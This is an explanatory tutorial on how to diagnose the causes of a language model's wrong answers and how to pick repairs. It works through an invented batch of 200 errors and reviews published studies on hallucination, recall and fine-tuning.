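An evaluator often has hundreds of wrong answers to explain, and running every test on each would take too long. It makes sense to start with the quick tests and those whose results are needed to interpret later tests.

### An order for the tests

1. **Repeat the question** 20 times with the original prompt and settings. A batch of wrong answers contains more than its share of bad luck, and some of the errors will rarely happen again. The repeats also provide a baseline for later comparisons.
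2. **Check the grading** by reading the replies that are still marked wrong. There is no point in looking for the cause of a correct answer.
3. **Test storage and recall** for each fact the question needs, using a neutral prompt with thinking off.
4. **Strip the prompt** by removing one instruction or piece of supplied text at a time.
5. **Supply the facts** in the prompt, so that the model only has to combine them.
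6. **Examine the trace**, or any working in the reply, and correct the first wrong step.

Supplying the facts also corrects errors of storage and recall, so it points to a failure to combine facts only if the model has already recalled each one on its own. For the same reason, an evaluator can't blame the prompt for a missing birthplace until the model has given the birthplace under a neutral prompt. The evaluator checks the trace last because reading it takes the most work, people disagree about where the first error is, and the provider may hide the trace.

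The evaluator can stop testing an error when one change produces at least 16 right answers in 20 tries and a harmless change of similar size does not. The evaluator can reasonably stop testing the whole batch when the unexplained errors are too few to change which repair the developer would try first.

### Two hundred wrong answers

Suppose a company's assistant has given 200 wrong answers, with thinking off but with some working shown in each reply. The numbers are invented:

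| Test | Errors tested | Finding | Errors explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 200 | Right in at least 10 of 20 tries, so a chance slip | 30 |
| Check the grading | 170 | The answer was acceptable | 20 |
| Test storage and recall | 150 | A fact is missing or stored wrongly | 25 |
| | | A fact is stored but not recalled | 50 |
| Strip the prompt | 75 | Removing one thing corrects the answer | 30 |
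| Supply the facts | 45 | The model fails to join facts from memory | 20 |
| Examine the working | 25 | Correcting one step corrects the answer | 10 |
| None | | Undetermined | 15 |

A quarter of the batch are chance slips and grading mistakes. Recall failures are the largest of the other classes, with 50 errors, followed by prompt errors, with 30. Even if the prompt had caused all 15 undetermined errors, recall failures would still outnumber prompt errors, so the developer could stop testing and work on recall first.

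The undetermined errors should stay in the results as their own class. Dividing them proportionally among the other classes would assume, without reason, that they resemble the errors the tests could explain.

These counts also assume that the tests make no mistakes. Suppose the storage test has a false-positive rate of 10%, meaning that it reports a problem for 10% of the errors where the model has in fact stored everything it needs. If $n$ errors enter a test, the test flags $f$ of them, and its false-positive rate is $r$, the number of real cases is

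$$x=\frac{f-rn}{1-r},$$

as long as the test catches every real case. Here that gives $(25-15)/0.9$, or about 11. The other 14 of the 25 "missing" facts would be false alarms, and a developer who added training text for all 25 would waste more than half the effort.

The same false-positive rate would matter less in the prompt test, where about 25 of the 30 flags would be correct, because fewer errors reach that test and a larger share of them come from the prompt. An evaluator can estimate the storage test's false-positive rate by running it on facts that the model recalls reliably, since every failure there is a false positive. For the prompt test, the evaluator can estimate the rate by rewording the prompt in a harmless way.

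### When two causes act together

The table gives each error one cause, but some errors need two changes before the answer comes right. Suppose a model answers a set of questions with and without a needed fact in the prompt, and with and without a strict length limit:

| | Length limit kept | Length limit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fact not supplied | 40% right | 50% right |
| Fact supplied | 55% right | 85% right |

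Together the two changes add 45 percentage points. If the evaluator supplies the fact first, the fact appears to add 15 points and removing the limit another 30. In the opposite order, removing the limit appears to add 10 points and the fact 35. Averaging the two orders gives

$$\text{fact}=\frac{15+35}{2}=25,\qquad \text{limit}=\frac{10+30}{2}=20.$$

This average is called the *Shapley value*, after a method in game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. It divides the 45 points fairly because the credit doesn't depend on which change came first. But it doesn't predict the effect of either change alone. Supplying the fact without removing the limit adds 15 points, not 25. The 25 points also don't mean that a missing fact caused the errors on 25% of the questions.

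The evaluator can't tell from the four percentages how many questions have each cause. If neither change ever spoils a right answer, between 20% and 30% of the questions need both changes. Finding the exact figure requires comparing the results question by question, because it depends on how many questions either change would correct by itself. A developer who can make only one change should compare the gains of 15 and 10 points, since the 45-point gain requires both.

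In the batch of 200, an error that needs two changes will remain after every test that makes only one, so it will probably be among the 15 undetermined errors. Trying pairs of changes on those 15 could explain some of them. When either of two changes would correct an error, the evaluator attributes it only to the cause tested first. To find out how often this happens, the evaluator can run every test on a random sample of the errors, without stopping at the first success.

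Another solution is to record several things about each error instead of choosing one cause. Yu and colleagues propose five entries in their survey of reasoning errors: whether the reasoning starts from an unsupported premise, whether it contains an invalid inference, whether later steps reuse an earlier error, whether the answer agrees with the visible trace, and whether the system broke a rule about when to answer. One wrong answer can have problems in several entries.

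### The mix of causes depends on the questions

The proportions in the table, such as a quarter of errors being recall failures, depend on the questions as well as the model. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations into "data-driven" ones, which come from flawed or missing knowledge, and "reasoning-driven" ones. It classifies 88.9% of 3,499 errors as reasoning-driven on Natural, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks, and 98.1% of 1,985 errors on MATH-500, a set of math problems.

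Math problems mostly test reasoning, so the second figure is not surprising. A test of birthplaces would probably give nearly the opposite result for the same model. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often bad reasoning causes a model's errors in ordinary use.

The counts are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't identify who or what labeled the errors, or which models made them. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so the 1,985 errors must come from several models or several attempts. The paper lists 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual ones, which leaves 20 unaccounted for, so the 19 may be a misprint for 39. With only two labels, an ignored instruction on Natural has to count as either a factual error or a reasoning error.

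The diagnosis depends heavily on how a study labels errors. In the isolation-replay study by Hu and colleagues, the judge model classified about 79% of the wrong answers to math problems as containing a "factual error", because it counted a wrong calculation as a false fact. Zeng and colleagues put almost all math errors in the opposite category. The two studies used different models and problems, but most of the disagreement probably comes from how they classified arithmetic mistakes.

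The theory in *HalluGuard* uses yet another division. It represents the right answer as a point $u^*$ in a space of meanings and the model's answer as a point $u_h$. If $\mathbb{E}[u_h]$ is the average of the model's answers over many tries, then

$$\|u^*-u_h\|\;\le\;\underbrace{\|u^*-\mathbb{E}[u_h]\|}_{\text{data-driven}}+\underbrace{\|u_h-\mathbb{E}[u_h]\|}_{\text{reasoning-driven}}.$$

The first term is large when the model's answers are wrong on average, and the second when they vary from one try to the next. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning. By this formula, a model that makes the same logical mistake every time has an entirely "data-driven" error, while a model that never learned Bong Joon Ho's birthplace and names a different Korean city each time has a large "reasoning-driven" term. Repeating the question measures much the same thing more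 directly.

### Predicting which repair will work

A correct diagnosis should predict which repairs will work. Since thinking recovers many stored facts but few unstored ones, turning it on should correct perhaps half of the 50 recall failures in the example and only a few of the 25 errors caused by missing facts. If it corrects 13 of those 25, the storage test probably missed facts that the model had stored.

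The repair has to be one that would fail if a rival diagnosis were correct. Search can repair both missing facts and failed recall, so its success doesn't show which problem the model had. WACK's corrective prompt is more informative in principle, because it can't supply a missing fact. Some of the tests are already small repairs. Stage replacement, for example, corrects part of a trace. In those cases the evaluator should write down the prediction and check it on new questions, since the same change would work again on the errors used for the diagnosis.

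Hu and colleagues found that earlier reasoning seems to mislead the model about something it can get right in isolation, and they tried to repair this through training. They started from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses several attempts at each question. In their version, the model also compares each step of an attempt with the other attempts, scoring it +1 if another attempt supports it, −1 if another contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Comparisons with successful attempts count four times as much as those with failed ones. Training then gives more credit to the steps that agree best with the other attempts.

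As expected if the diagnosis is correct, the targeted kind of error fell most in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 22.8% of problems to 16.9%. Errors that the model repeated in isolation fell only slightly, from 3.8% to 3.2%, and contradictions of earlier text rose from 7.1% to 7.7%.

But the comparison is between the new method and no further training, so it doesn't show how ordinary GRPO would have affected the same errors. Ordinary GRPO raised this model's average score on seven benchmarks from 57.8 to 64.3, and the new method raised it to 66.0, so most of the overall improvement didn't depend on checking the steps. The repair also can't rule out the main alternative diagnosis, that many of the errors were chance slips, because training the model to agree with itself should reduce those too.

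*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) is a better example of a recall test guiding a repair. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it to imitate example answers. If those answers contain facts that the model doesn't know, it may learn to state things whether or not it knows them. Becker and colleagues removed such facts from the examples. To test whether the base model knew a claim, they had another model write five questions about it, and the base model answered each question twice. They kept the claim if at least two of the questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it.

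They trained Qwen3-4B on the original examples and on the edited ones, then asked each version for biographies of 500 people:

| | Original examples | Edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |

Going by the percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but the model also refused half of the requests and gave only half as many supported claims. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals were about subjects on which the ordinary version hallucinated, though on a second benchmark the model also refused some questions about well-known subjects. The result fits the diagnosis that the original examples had taught the model to guess. It also shows why a developer should count lost answers as well as prevented errors.

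### Repairs that cause new errors

Training changes the whole model, so a repair for one kind of error can cause others. Wu and colleagues looked for such trade-offs by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM: the base model, the standard instruction-tuned version, and a version fine-tuned on worked solutions to grade-school math problems. These are the error rates:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-tuned |
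|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.99% | 95.17% | 89.09% |
| Knowledge error | 43.15% | 38.61% | 67.02% |
| Knowledge missing | 11.95% | 11.78% | 29.56% |
| Instruction following | 35.28% | 33.76% | 61.87% |

Reasoning tuning made everything much worse except mathematics, which improved slightly, from 28 right answers to 61 out of 559. Wu and colleagues also report that instruction tuning caused some loss in reasoning, but the difference was 0.18 points, or one question.

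The large increases may come from a change in how the model answered rather than a loss of knowledge. After training only on worked math solutions, it may have answered everything in that style and ignored the required format. This would directly raise the error rate for instruction following. It could also raise the rate for missing knowledge, where most questions need the exact reply "No_Info", and the rate for knowledge errors if the grader couldn't find the answer. Reading some of the replies would show whether this happened.

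Even if the loss of knowledge is real, one small model and one narrow dataset can't show what reasoning training does in general, especially since developers of leading models train on a far wider mixture of tasks. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same model on an equal amount of text about something else. If its knowledge scores fell as much, the cause would be narrow training rather than training in reasoning.

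Broader evidence on whether reasoning training reduces hallucinations is mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reviews a study in which supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations, while either stage alone tended to increase them. It also reviews a study in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucinations even after supervised fine-tuning.

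Such studies are hard to compare because the models usually differ in their data, rewards and several other things at once. Yu and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. If $\Delta R$ is the change in reasoning ability after one specified change to training, and $\Delta F$ is the change in factual reliability, a trade-off exists when

$$\Delta R>\delta_R\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta F<-\delta_F,$$

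where $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest differences that matter. Everything else about the training and the evaluation has to stay the same. Among the 58 sources they reviewed for this question, they found no comparison that established such a trade-off. That leaves the question open, and it would be wrong to read it as evidence that reasoning training is harmless.

A single training run can also produce both gains and losses. Atmakuru and Goyal, who showed that models learn falsehoods from their own thinking, also report that reinforcement learning improved accuracy on new questions, by an average of 3.2% for trivia and 8.9% for questions about a set of articles and stories. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the falsehoods.

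The evidence on teaching a model new facts is much clearer, because the experiments have better controls. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on other facts they had known before training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these other facts reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall this way when the model was trained only on facts it already knew, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

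The new facts seem to interfere with old ones that resemble them. In one example, a model that learns that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece starts to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting when random codes replaced the invented names. This counts against the idea that the model forgets because it runs out of room for new facts.

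The best remedy they tested was *self-distillation*, which penalizes the model for moving too far from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}},$$

where the first term measures how badly the model predicts the training answers, the second measures how far its probabilities have moved, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. With this penalty, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. If the developer doesn't want to teach new facts at all, training only the attention layers also works. The model then learned the question format and only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones stayed at 93%.

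For the 25 missing facts in the example, a search system would avoid this risk. A developer who prefers fine-tuning should also retest several hundred questions that the model used to answer correctly, including some about people and places similar to those in the new facts. Testing only the 25 repaired answers would miss errors that the training caused elsewhere.
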